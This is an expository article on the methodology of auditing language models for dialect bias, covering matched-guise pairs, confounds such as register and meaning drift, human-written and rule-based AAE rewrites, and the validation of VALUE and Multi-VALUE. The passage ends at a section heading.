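# The validity of machine-generated dialect and translation pairs in language model audits

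## What a dialect or translation guise is and what an audit asks of it

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Many organisations use these models to answer questions, sort complaints or help choose among job applicants, so auditors test whether the models treat people differently because of the dialect or language they write in. Usually, the auditor prepares one message in two versions, one in a standard variety and one in another dialect or language, gives each to the model as if a person had written it, and compares the answers. Each version is a *guise*, and two guises with the same intended meaning make a *pair*.

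The comparison depends on how well the two versions match. A second version that is ruder, vaguer or clumsier than the first may get a worse answer for that reason alone, even if the model is not biased against the dialect. Programs now write many of these second versions, so it is important to know what a guise has to hold constant. Psychologists used recorded voices to study this problem long before language models existed.

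### Lambert's bilingual speakers

In 1958 and 1959, Wallace Lambert and three colleagues studied how young people in Montreal viewed the city's two languages. Soukup, in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, quotes the procedure from their 1960 paper. They recorded four bilingual men, each reading a passage of philosophical prose in French and in a fluent English translation. Two other men supplied filler voices. The recordings alternated between French and English, with each bilingual man's two readings placed as far apart as possible. The listeners believed they were hearing ten different men.

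In *Thirty Years After Bill 101* (Kircher, 2014), 130 English- and French-speaking Montrealers with an average age of 18.5 rated each voice on traits such as intelligence and dependability, using six-point scales. Each score was the English guise's rating minus the French guise's, so +3 on intelligence meant that a listener had judged the same man three points more intelligent in English than in French. Both English- and French-speaking listeners rated the English guises more favourably.

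Using one speaker for both guises held the voice and the message constant. Preston (1963), in *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices*, repeated the experiment with eight speakers and 172 listeners. In all but one combination of speakers and listeners, ratings differed significantly between two speakers nearly twice as often as between one speaker's two languages. If Lambert had recorded some men in French and others in English, differences between the men could easily have outweighed the difference between the languages. Preston also found that English Canadian listeners tended to prefer men in English but women in French, which Lambert could not have found because all his speakers were men.

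The control was never complete. Preston pointed out that a person's voice may change with the language, so a man might be rated lower in French because he sounds different in it. One of Lambert's four speakers used Parisian French and another a lower-class rural French, while all the English guises were middle-class, so for the second man social class changed with the language. The English text was a translation, so the first matched-guise experiment also used a translated guise. This probably did little harm to its conclusion, because an awkward translation would have lowered the ratings of the English voices, which were still rated higher.

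Kircher argues that questionnaires about attitudes to French mostly bring out what people consider acceptable to say, while ratings of unfamiliar voices bring out more private reactions. In a 2007 study of 147 Montreal students, Kircher used both methods. The students acknowledged in the questionnaire that an emotional attachment to French was desirable, but their ratings of the voices favoured English.

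### From voices to word probabilities

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this design to language models by using texts instead of voices, and called it *matched-guise probing*. They compared African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English associated with Black Americans, with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools and offices treat as standard. Of the 36 or more matched-guise studies with human participants that Soukup found for 2000 to 2010, six had already used written guises.

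One of their pairs comes from a tweet. The AAE guise begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". The SAE guise has "I am so happy" at the start and "because they feel too real" at the end. Neither mentions race. The experimenters put each text *t* into a prompt template *v*, for example: A person who says "*t*" tends to be. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could read off p(x | v(t)), the probability of a trait word *x*, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", after the prompt that contained *t*. They did this for both guises and took the logarithm of the ratio. The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the score for a trait word as the average over all *n* pairs:

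$$q(x; v, \theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid v(t_a^i); \theta)}{p(x \mid v(t_s^i); \theta)}$$

Here $t_a^i$ is the AAE text in pair *i*, $t_s^i$ is its SAE counterpart, and $\theta$ is the model. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the AAE text and 0.002 after the SAE text. The ratio is 2, so the pair adds about 0.69 to the sum before it is divided by *n*. A pair with the reverse result would subtract the same amount. A positive average means that the model associates the word more with AAE than with SAE. The word's general frequency has no effect because it is a factor in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

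Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's predictions unpredictably, so the experimenters averaged scores across nine templates ("He says", "People who say" and so on). The trait words were 37 adjectives from a series of American studies, the first published in 1933, in which people chose the words that best described an ethnic group. The pairs were 2,019 AAE tweets and their SAE translations.

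The five adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people and contained no dialect, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". This difference resembles the one Kircher found between responses to voices and responses to questionnaires.

The experiment's best-known result comes from a hypothetical trial. The prompt said that a person was accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as that person's statement, and stopped at "should be". The experimenters checked whether "convicted" or "acquitted" was the likelier next word, after correcting for how probable each word was without any statement. "Convicted" was likelier in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in AAE and in 62.1% when it was in SAE. The gap was wider in the later models (49.8% against 35.3%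 for GPT-4) than in GPT-2 (67.3% against 63.6%), and there was no gap in the largest version of GPT-2. The overall figures combine results from translated pairs and unrelated tweets in the two dialects, so they do not measure the effect of the pairs alone.

These numbers are dated, since the newest model in the experiment was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, but later work finds an effect in the same direction. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three more recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The AAE versions still received worse ratings, and the disparity grew when a model was given both versions together. That second result calls for some caution, because a model given both versions can respond to every difference between them, including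 any that the translators introduced by accident.

### What a written dialect consists of

Linguists describe a dialect, like a language, as having a grammar, a vocabulary and a system of sounds, as Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) explain in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. All three can appear in writing. AAE grammar includes "be" for something habitual, and the absence of "is" in "she working". Its vocabulary includes "finna", which marks the immediate future. Its sounds show up in spelling, as when people on Twitter write "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about". Each such trait is a *dialect feature*. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight such features one at a time, and each evoked the stereotypes, though some did so far more strongly than others.

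A dialect also includes conversational habits, such as how people address one another, joke, complain, or swear among friends, and lists of dialect features tend to miss these. Harvey and colleagues recall the case of Warren Demesme, a suspect in Louisiana who asked the police for a "lawyer, dawg". The grammar of his request was clear, but the state's Supreme Court did not recognise "dawg" as a form of address. It treated the request as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog", and Demesme lost the protection that asking for a lawyer should have given him.

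A dialect feature follows a rule of its own, whereas an error breaks a rule that the writer would otherwise follow. In African American English (AAE), the verb form distinguishes "she be working", which means she usually works, from "she working", which means she is working now. Speakers of AAE can leave out "is" in "she working", but not at the end of "I know where she is". A program that deletes every "is" therefore produces ungrammatical AAE. That text no longer tests what the auditor wanted to test, since a model might react to the broken rule rather than to the dialect.

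Harvey and colleagues note that linguists contest the label "standard", and that many regard SAE as a construction rather than a variety that anyone grows up speaking. In practice, the name usually refers to the English of offices and classrooms, so someone who turns a tweet into SAE is likely to make it more formal as well. But *register*, the level of formality of a text, can vary within any dialect, since AAE speakers also write formal letters and SAE speakers also send sloppy messages to their friends.

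### What a measured gap contains

The difference between a model's answers to the two guises is therefore a mixture. A simple way to write it is as a sum:

$$G = D + M + R + F + P$$

*G* is the gap the auditor measures. *D* is the dialect effect, the change in the model's output caused by the dialect features themselves, and it is the only term the auditor wants to estimate.

*M* stands for meaning drift, any difference in meaning introduced when one version was made from the other. In one of the example pairs that Hofmann and colleagues print, the AAE writer is "finna go to sleep", which means about to go to sleep, while the SAE writer is "finally going to sleep". The translator evidently took "finna" for "finally", so the SAE writer sounds overdue for sleep.

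*R* is register, which differs even in the pair about the bad dream. Changing "be" to "am" changes the dialect, but changing "cus" to "because" mostly changes the formality, since plenty of people who write SAE also type "cus" to their friends.

*F* is fluency, how smoothly a text reads and how well a model can predict it. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. For the largest version of GPT-2, Hofmann and colleagues report an average perplexity of 296 on AAE tweets and 96 on SAE tweets. Constructions that are rare in a model's training data raise perplexity however well people use them, so this difference does not show that the AAE tweets were badly written. Part of it belongs to *D*, but exactly how much can't be determined from the perplexity figures. Typing errors are easier to deal with because an auditor can keep them in both versions.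 Some of the translated tweets keep them, and in one pair the run-together "testtomorrow" appears on both sides.

*P* covers traces of the production method, such as the habits of the program or model that wrote the guises. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), for example, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each rewrote American consumers' financial complaints into 36 guises that varied by age, education, social class and type of area, with an instruction to preserve every fact. Each model then made decisions about its own guises, so a difference between the two models' decisions could come from how they decide or from how they write. The paper acknowledges this problem and avoids it for its third decision system by comparing results on the same set of rewrites.

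The sum is a simplification. The terms can interact. For example, a swear word might count against a writer more in AAE than in SAE, and then no single number for *R* would be correct. The terms can also be positive or negative. A program that exaggerates the dialect into caricature may widen the gap, while one that tones it down may hide a real effect. Still, the 6.6 points between the two conviction rates are a value of *G*, and a single subtraction cannot separate five unknowns. To learn how much of the gap is *D*, an auditor needs further measurements, and each of the usual checks addresses one term. Auditors can compare the two versions' content to check *M* and use texts of equal formality to check *R*. For *F*, they can collect speakers' judgements of naturalness and run *noise controls*, which are standard texts with random errors added. For *P*, they can make the same pairs by two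 different methods. Hofmann and colleagues ran controls with noisy text and with other dialects.

Asking a model the same question many times does not replace these checks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports 144,402 responses from 19 models, but they all come from 35 pairs, 15 of self-introductions and 20 of messages, which the researchers built by applying features from a documented list. The paper states that testing pair by pair "eliminates text-level confounds". Pairing removes the effect of anything the two versions share, such as the topic, but a difference within a pair remains and recurs in all fifty repetitions. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) uses 15 pairs, so one bad translation makes up nearly 7% of its evidence.

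### Two questions behind one comparison

Auditors use pairs to test whether these features change the model's output and whether the model treats speakers of the dialect worse. Reports of their results often conflate the two questions.

An experiment on features can answer the first question even if the texts are quite artificial. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, used a program to insert AAE grammar into ordinary SAE sentences of 10 to 15 words. Sentences with at least three features evoked stronger stereotypes than sentences with one. No AAE speaker wrote these sentences, but the experiment didn't require it, because the experimenters knew exactly which features they had added.

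To answer the second question, an auditor has to know how speakers of the dialect actually write to the system under test and what responses they get. Harvey and colleagues took this approach when they audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, for what they call quality-of-service harm, meaning that a system works less well for some people than for others. Rufus gave lower-quality responses to prompts in minoritized dialects of English, and typing errors made the problem worse. This kind of finding describes the help a customer receives, whereas a trait word's probability is at most a hint of how a system might behave.

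The two answers can differ. A model may react strongly to habitual "be" and yet do little harm in a service whose customers rarely write it. Soukup cites the sociolinguist William Labov's axiom that there are no single-style speakers. People shift between varieties depending on whom they are addressing and what they want to achieve. Critics of the original technique similarly objected that it uses one way of speaking to represent a whole group. Conversely, a model might ignore every grammatical feature and still serve AAE speakers worse because of the subjects they write about. Dialect and topic are correlated in real text, so Hofmann and colleagues warn that an audit that holds meaning constant may underestimate the harm.

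An audit's conclusions about how models treat a group can depend greatly on which variety represents that group, as Abdullah and Orji (2026) show for Nigerians in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They gave ten models 260 statements, each in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and measured the probability of adjectives related to housing. The two Nigerian varieties share a national identity but differ greatly in prestige. All ten models linked Pidgin, like AAE, to more negative adjectives than SAE. Nigerian Standard English did better than SAE when the prompt concerned a prospective tenant and worse as the relationship became closer, up to a roommate.

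One standard for judging whether a pair suits its question is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Harvey and colleagues examined the translated tweets behind matched-guise probing and found a pair in which the AAE tweet tells men to "die real slow", while the SAE version says that men do not tolerate pain very well and asks what the reader thinks. A model that judged the writer of the AAE tweet to be more aggressive would be right, and an auditor who counted this as prejudice against AAE would be measuring a difference in content instead.

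*Ecological validity* is the degree to which the conditions of a test resemble those in which people use the system. The hypothetical trial has low ecological validity because its only evidence is a tweet unrelated to any crime, and no court decides cases that way. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to see how dialect affects a decision in the absence of real evidence, which is a version of the first question, and the setup is reasonable for that purpose. But it supports only a weak inference about what would happen to an actual defendant whose file also held testimony and a police report.

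Auditors can obtain pairs in four ways. People can write them, as when paid online workers turned the AAE tweets into SAE. A program can find constructions in a standard text and rewrite them by fixed linguistic rules. Auditors can also instruct a language model to rewrite a text in a certain dialect or to sound like a certain kind of person. For audits that compare languages, a machine translation system can translate the text.

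Some audits combine these methods, so the production term varies between comparisons. Abdullah and Orji took their AAE statements from tweets and the SAE versions from human translators, but a language model wrote both Nigerian versions, which two native speakers checked. They found the harshest penalties for Nigerian Pidgin. That ranking may be correct, but it compares AAE that people wrote on Twitter with Pidgin that a model generated.

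## Pairs written by people

People can make a pair in either direction. In *dialect-first* work, researchers collect text that speakers of a dialect wrote for their own reasons, then pay someone to write a standard version. In *standard-first* work, they ask speakers of the dialect to rewrite a standard text. One guise is the original and the other is a kind of translation, so the direction determines which one contains the translator's mistakes.

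Dialect-first pairs keep the dialect as people use it, including its conversational habits. The distortion occurs in the standard version, whose writer may misread the original, tidy it up or tone it down. Tidying and toning down both make the standard guise look better, so they tend to make the measured gap larger than the dialect effect. The auditor is also limited to the subjects the speakers happened to write about, and tweets, for example, rarely contain mortgage applications.

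Standard-first pairs let the auditor choose the subject. A maths problem has the same correct answer in both versions, so the auditor can count right answers instead of comparing adjectives. But the speakers are writing dialect on request, often about things they would rarely discuss in it, and they know that someone wants to see the dialect. They may use more dialect features than usual, or stay unusually close to the standard sentence.

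### Two thousand tweets and their SAE versions

The 2,019 pairs that Hofmann and colleagues used are dialect-first. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) created them for *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, a study of how GPT-2, an early language model, continued a tweet in each variety. They took the AAE side from TwitterAAE, a collection that other researchers had built by linking the locations of tweets to census data on local residents. They kept tweets of at least 15 words that a statistical model rated at least 99.9% likely to be AAE, and removed hashtags and emoji. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the SAE versions.

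Workers had to be in the US and have an approval rate above 97% on earlier tasks, but they did not have to speak AAE, which probably explains how "finna" became "finally". Each worker read the whole tweet, then translated the last five words separately from the rest, because the GPT-2 test required an opening for the model to continue and an ending for comparison. A matched-guise audit does not need this split, but the SAE texts it uses are still two separately translated pieces joined together.

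Groenwold and colleagues knew that people who don't speak AAE often misunderstand it, so they had AAE speakers check 156 randomly chosen pairs. Native speakers judged 90% of the pairs equivalent in meaning, and people who switch between AAE and SAE judged 95% equivalent. If the 90% figure holds for the whole set, about 200 pairs are not equivalent, though with a sample of 156 the number could be anywhere from roughly 100 to 300. The checkers judged only whether the two phrases meant the same, so a pair could pass even if one phrase was much politer than the other.

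They also asked raters to compare the endings of the original AAE tweets with the endings of the workers' SAE versions, and to pick the one more likely to be machine-generated. 48% chose the SAE ending and 31% chose the AAE ending. People had written both, so the SAE versions apparently read less like human writing than the tweets did.

### What the workers changed

Harvey and colleagues argue that auditors should not use these pairs for matched-guise probing, because they differ in formality and profanity as well as dialect. The instructions to workers caused part of the problem. Groenwold and colleagues described SAE to the workers as English for "a formal context, such as in professional communication". They also asked for changes that alter register rather than dialect. Workers were to replace or expand acronyms, so that "lol" might become "That's funny", correct punctuation and capitals,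 and remove emoticons. The worked example makes similar changes to a tweet about a husband's night out, removing a sad face and replacing "hubby" with "my husband".

The workers also made unrequested changes to swear words. They were told to keep them, except for the n-word, which they had to translate. Harvey and colleagues searched the pairs for ten other common swear words and found that in over 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet had more of them than its SAE version. This matters because language models tend to answer toxic prompts with more toxic text, whatever the dialect.

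Some workers also expanded contractions, which made the SAE versions stiffer and longer. In one pair, "that's funny" became "that is funny" and "don't want" became "do not want". Apart from "ppl" for "people", the original tweet in that pair is ordinary informal SAE with no AAE grammar. This can happen because a statistical model picked the tweets. Any difference in a model's answers to the two versions must come from formality and wording, but an audit would count it as an effect of dialect.

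A shorter pair, which Kondapally and colleagues print, shows how the changes mix. The tweet begins "He up stairs right now and I'm down here getting ready" and continues "its about to go down nite nite". The SAE version differs from it as follows:

| In the tweet | In the SAE version | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "He up" | "He is up…" | Dialect: AAE allows the sentence without "is" |
| "up stairs" | "upstairs" | Spelling |
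| "ready its" | "ready. It's" | Punctuation and capitals |
| "go down nite" | "go down. Night" | Punctuation and informal spelling |

Only the added "is" changes the dialect. When a model rated the two versions side by side from 1 to 5, it gave the SAE version 2 for incoherence and the tweet 5. It gave the same two scores for unsophistication. The missing "is", the missing full stops or "nite nite" may have caused the difference. An auditor could find out by making two more versions, one that adds only "is" and one that makes every other change.

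It is hard to say how much of the published bias comes from such changes. The swearing affects a minority of pairs, while the instructions on punctuation and formality applied to all of them, so formality is probably the more widespread flaw. Harvey and colleagues suggest using unrelated SAE tweets from the same collection, which are likely to be about as informal as the AAE tweets. That would improve the match in register, but the paired tweets would no longer have the same meaning. Hofmann and colleagues also ran experiments that inserted single features into SAE sentences. These don't depend on the crowdworkers, and they give better evidence that dialect has some effect. The size of a gap measured on the translated tweets is much less trustworthy.

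Auditors still use the pairs. Kondapally and colleagues (2026) used them, and note that tweets do not cover the full diversity of AAE. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) used them to test whether training on human preferences changes a model's covert bias, and found little change. One model, Llama 3 8B, linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to AAE, and neutral traits to SAE. Workers who removed swearing and emoticons may have made the SAE versions blander, which could explain this pattern. But another model, Mistral, showed a distinctly different pattern, so blandness can't be the whole explanation.

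The flaws can also carry over to new versions made from this set. Abdullah and Orji made their Nigerian versions from its SAE sentences, not from the tweets. Where a crowdworker had removed a swear word, the Nigerian Pidgin version probably lacks it too, while the AAE tweet still has it. The differences between the AAE and Pidgin versions therefore include some of the crowdworkers' edits.

### When AAE speakers write the standard version

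Deas, Grieser and colleagues, in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, also had AAE texts rewritten in standard English, but by four writers who spoke AAE themselves: two linguistics students, a computer science student and a social work scientist. The originals came from six sources, including Reddit posts and comments, tweets, hip-hop lyrics, linguistic interview transcripts, and focus groups about grief in Harlem. This range reduces the risk of attributing to AAE what is specific to Twitter.

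The writers had to standardise alternative spellings, keep hashtags and usernames, keep profanity and restore any censored letters, and avoid unnecessary changes. They could mark a text as having no reasonable counterpart. The researchers dropped the texts marked this way, which left 346 of the 372 sampled. Groenwold and colleagues' instructions include no such option, so a worker who did not understand a tweet had to guess.

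To see how far the writers agreed, Deas and colleagues had all four rewrite the same 72 texts, and gave each pair of writers a further batch in common. They measured the distance between two versions by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and then calculated

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average distance between two writers' versions of the same text, and $D_e$ is the average distance after shuffling, when the versions mostly belong to different texts. The result was 0.80, so two versions of one text differed about a fifth as much as versions of unrelated texts. That sounds better than it is. Two people who lightly edit the same sentence will share most of its words even if one of them has misunderstood it. The figure shows that the writers were consistent, which is useful, but not that they were right.

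Members of the same group also rated one another's work on five-point scales. The standard versions averaged 4.53 for meaning and 4.67 for tone, but some were poor. "Moms always buyin groceries" became "Mam is always buying groceries", which scored 2 for meaning. Another standard version contains "they supposed to protect us", without the "are" that SAE requires.

Profanity fell even in the pairs written by people. The AAE originals averaged 0.33 words per text from a fixed list of offensive terms, and the standard versions averaged 0.25. In the tweets, the average fell from 0.78 to 0.54. The n-word may account for much of this drop, since in one printed example the writer replaced it and kept the other swearing. Deas and colleagues note that speakers of AAE can use the word to refer to themselves, which outsiders and language models often miss. In that example, the right translation is "me".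 No instruction to the writer can make such a pair match in both meaning and profanity, so an auditor should report results with and without the pairs that contain the word.

### ReDial: reasoning problems in AAE

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a dataset of 1,216 standard English prompts and their rewrites by speakers of African American English (AAE). The prompts come from seven existing tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Because every prompt has a known answer, a lower score on the AAE versions means that the model solved fewer problems, and scoring doesn't require anyone to judge whether a word such as "loud" is an insult.

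A data vendor recruited 13 writers who described themselves as proficient in AAE, and people with a computer science background handled the programming prompts. Lin and colleagues chose not to test the writers' identity, because dialects have no sharp boundaries. The writers had to make each prompt sound natural to speakers of their dialect while leaving numbers, units, equations, names and code unchanged. They could add or delete fillers, but had to leave anything they were unsure about as it was.

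A different AAE speaker then read each prompt and edited whatever sounded unnatural. People who did not speak AAE checked that each prompt kept the essential information. Finally, GPT-4o judged three times whether the AAE version was a valid paraphrase. People inspected the prompts it rejected all three times, which was sensible because models misread AAE. The AAE speakers revised faulty prompts until all of them passed.

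This process is far more careful than the one behind the tweets, but the paired versions in the printed samples still differ in more than dialect. One programming problem is to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The standard version gives only an input and the result, "False". The AAE version adds an explanation, "cuz ain't none of 'em numbers close enough", which might help a model. It also opens with "Aight, so here" and later includes "feel me?", while the standard version has no conversational phrases. A maths prompt has the typing error "tehn" only in the AAE version.

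People who check the numbers can also miss a change in meaning. In one AAE prompt, a seller sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and then sold "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday. GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday, which contradicts the 4. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure of reasoning, but it is a natural reading because the same sentence has just compared Sunday's gingerbread with Saturday's. If the standard prompt says only "15 boxes", the writer changed the problem by adding "more", and the checkers may have missed it because the 15 was still there.

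*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which introduces REAL-AAE, a larger set of AAE tweets with machine-written standard versions, objects that ReDial's AAE is not naturally occurring. People asked to write AAE may use its features more heavily than they would when typing to a chatbot. However, Lin and colleagues put the standard text in the editing box for the writers to alter, which could have kept their phrasing closer to the standard. Only a comparison with prompts that AAE speakers wrote unasked could show which effect was stronger. ReDial does suit the narrower question of whether a model can still solve a problem when an AAE speaker restates it. For most of the models tested, human rewriting lowered scores more than rule-based rewriting did.

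### How to commission pairs

The choice of direction depends on the audit's question. If speakers have already written to the kind of service under test, the pairs should start from their messages. If no such messages exist, or if the audit needs known answers, the pairs should start from standard text.

The writers need to use both varieties and to write the dialect in the kind of situation the audit concerns. Someone who texts friends in AAE may never have written a complaint in it. The writers also need to come from more than one social circle. Eleven of the 13 ReDial writers gave personal details. Nine of those 11 were men, and all 11 were between 23 and 35 and had degrees. Their AAE may differ from that of older speakers or people without degrees.

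Give the writers the whole text at once, two or three worked examples, and rules like these:

- Keep every fact, name, number and request. Add no explanations.
- Keep the purpose and the mood. A threat stays a threat, and a joke stays a joke.
- Keep swear words at the same strength. Follow the separate rule for the n-word.
- Leave punctuation, capitals, emoticons, abbreviations and typing errors as they are.
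- Do not expand or add contractions unless the dialect requires it.
- Change only grammar, vocabulary and spellings that belong to the dialect.
- If no natural counterpart exists, say so and move on.

The auditor has to decide in advance whether writers may use fillers. Forbidding them removes some of a dialect's conversational habits, while allowing them in only one version makes that version chattier. For pairs that start from a standard text, a good solution is to have SAE speakers rewrite that text too, as they would say it to a friend. Both versions are then rewrites of the same formal text, and the auditor compares casual AAE with casual SAE.

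Writers can now get a rewrite from a chatbot in seconds, so the auditor also has to make sure that people do the writing themselves. Lin and colleagues banned AI tools and disabled copying and pasting. A writer could still retype a chatbot's answer from a phone, but editing the text directly was usually less work.

The number of writers matters as much as the number of texts. ReDial has one writer per prompt. Lin and colleagues argue that 1,600 prompts divided among four writers offer about as much diversity as 400 prompts that all four rewrite. That is reasonable for an overall average, but it leaves no way to tell whether a large gap on one prompt comes from the prompt itself or from the writer's phrasing. ReDial also used specially recruited writers for the programming prompts, so any difference between programming and maths results could be partly due to the writers.

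More prompts don't cure this. Suppose the average gap varies from writer to writer with a standard deviation of *s*. If *W* writers share the prompts equally, their differences add a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{W}}$$

to the overall result, however many prompts they rewrite. With *s* at 4 percentage points, four writers leave an uncertainty of 2 points and 13 writers leave about 1.1. A workable plan is to use at least ten writers, have two of them independently rewrite a tenth or more of the texts, and have another speaker check every text. If the audit will draw conclusions about individual texts, each text needs two or three writers.

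For every pair, researchers should keep the source text, the first draft, the checker's edits, and a code for the writer. They should record the writer's region, age group and experience with the dialect if the writer agrees to share them. They should also publish the exact instructions and the number of texts that writers rejected. Then they should count words, swear words, contractions and punctuation marks on each side of the pairs. These counts take minutes and would have revealed most of what Harvey and colleagues found in the tweets.

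The main obstacle is cost. If each of 1,216 prompts takes 15 minutes to rewrite and check, the job takes 304 hours. At the $18 to $27 an hour that Deas and colleagues paid, that costs about $5,500 to $8,200, before any vendor's fee. A company can easily afford this, but an outside auditor may not be able to afford it for ten dialects. Harvey and colleagues call text from the speakers themselves the "gold standard". For auditors who cannot pay for it, they recommend a rule-based program built on linguists' records of each dialect, and advise having native speakers check its output when the stakes are high.

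## Rule-based dialect transformation

A *rule-based transformation* is a program that rewrites standard text by fixed rules. It can produce thousands of pairs at almost no cost. It changes only the constructions its rules cover, and the auditor knows which rules it applied, which is hard to establish when a person or a language model does the rewriting. But the program applies a rule wherever the grammar seems to allow it, whether or not a speaker would.

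Harvey and colleagues recommend a program called Multi-VALUE to auditors on a small budget. It grew out of the earlier VALUE, which covers only AAE.

### Eleven rules for AAE

Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*, turned linguists' descriptions of AAE into 11 rules. One deletes "is" and "are", so "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before". Another turns "She studies linguistics" into "She study linguistics", and another drops the possessive ending, as in "Rolanda bed". The rest cover:

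- double negatives ("He don't have no camera")
- negated openings ("don't no suffering last forever")
- "done" and "been" for completed and long-past actions
- "gonna" and "finna" for the future
- "got" for "have"
- "it" or "dey" for "there"
- relative clauses without "who" or "that"
- expressions built on the word "ass" ("I divorced his ass")

VALUE also swaps words. Ziems and colleagues knew of no comprehensive AAE dictionary, so they derived a list from tweets with a statistical model that finds words used in similar contexts, then removed bad matches by hand. That left 1,988 word pairs. When a standard word has several AAE counterparts, the program picks one at random. Some of these swaps would spoil a matched-guise audit. "Probably" can become "def", which usually means "definitely". "Huge" can become "bigass", and "dude" can become the n-word. The AAE writer may then sound surer and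 cruder than the SAE writer for reasons that have little to do with grammar. In one dataset the team converted, the "ass" rule alone changed 48% of the items.

VALUE was built to test whether models still understand a sentence after it is put into dialect, and swearing matters less there. An auditor who wants to know how a model judges the writer should switch off the word swaps and the "ass" rule.

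To check the grammar rules, three AAE speakers from Atlanta's Black community judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. The "ass" rule was left out because the speakers found it sensitive. By majority vote, the other ten rules were correct in 91% to 98% of cases. If all three speakers have to agree, the figure drops to 85% for the best rule and to 58% for the rules for "it" or "dey" and for relative clauses. Agreement between the speakers was low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but such measures tend to be low when nearly all the answers are the same.

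The speakers then helped build a more reliable test set by either accepting the program's version of each sentence as natural or writing their own. They accepted about 69% of roughly 17,000 versions, a far lower share than the accuracy of the individual rules would suggest.

### From a catalogue to a changed sentence

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held et al., 2022) extended the method to 50 dialects of English. Its features come from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database in which 87 linguists documented 235 grammatical features across 75 varieties and rated how common each feature is in each variety. *Multi-VALUE* has rules for 189 of these features. For each of the 50 dialects, the rules cover at least 80% of the features eWAVE lists.

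The program first parses the sentence, labeling each word's part of speech and identifying how the words relate, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. It then goes through the rules for the chosen dialect one by one. If the sentence contains the construction that a rule needs, the program applies the rule with a probability that depends on the eWAVE rating.

The "give" passive of Colloquial Singapore English is a good example. Take the sentence "The boy was scolded by his teacher." The parser has to find a main verb in the past participle ("scolded"), the subject of the passive ("the boy") and the person who acts ("his teacher"). The program keeps the subject, adds "give", puts the teacher next, and ends with the verb in its base form:

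The boy give his teacher scold.

The boy is still the one being scolded. The rule leaves "The boy was scolded" unchanged because the sentence doesn't name who did the scolding.

The program applies a feature 100% of the time if eWAVE rates it as obligatory in the dialect, 60% if it is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% if it is rare. It never applies a feature that eWAVE records as absent or has no information about. Only three dialects in the catalogue have the "give" passive. It is pervasive or obligatory in Colloquial Singapore English and rare in Philippine English and the English of Tristan da Cunha.

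These percentages are rough conventions and not counts of how often speakers use a feature, and 30% is a lot for something rare. If a sentence has six places where a rare feature could go, the chance that it ends up with at least one is

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88$$

so a dialect with many rare features will show some of them in most long sentences. The random choice also means that two runs on the same sentence can give different results. An auditor therefore has to save the actual outputs, because the name of the tool and the dialect are not enough for anyone else to reconstruct the pairs.

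### What the validation covered

Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk and screened them with a short grammar quiz to confirm that they spoke the dialect they claimed. The annotators saw about 19,000 sentence pairs, each a standard sentence and its transformed version, and marked any highlighted change that looked ungrammatical. Three annotators were to judge each transformation, with the majority deciding. The annotators judged 92 rules on at least five different sentences each. All 92 were more than 81% accurate, and 55 were 100% accurate.

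These are good results, but they exclude the other 97 rules, which had too few sentences for a score. Five sentences is also a low minimum, since a rule that is right five times out of five could still be wrong up to 45% of the time (at the usual 95% confidence level).

The annotators were spread very unevenly across dialects. Twenty-nine spoke Chicano English, 13 colloquial American English and 11 Indian English. The remaining 19 covered seven other dialects. Only one annotator spoke urban AAE, so three speakers of the dialect cannot have judged those sentences. Forty of the 50 dialects, including Colloquial Singapore English, had no annotator.

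A Multi-VALUE rule that several dialects share needs only one score, so speakers of one dialect may validate a rule for another. This may be harmless for a simple feature, but Appalachian speakers cannot tell an auditor whether a whole sentence sounds like AAE. The rule that deletes "is" before a noun, a well-known feature of AAE, is not among the 92 scored rules, and nobody has published a score for it. It is probably sound, because VALUE's similar rule scored 96.6% with the speakers in Atlanta.

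### Why accurate rules make inaccurate sentences

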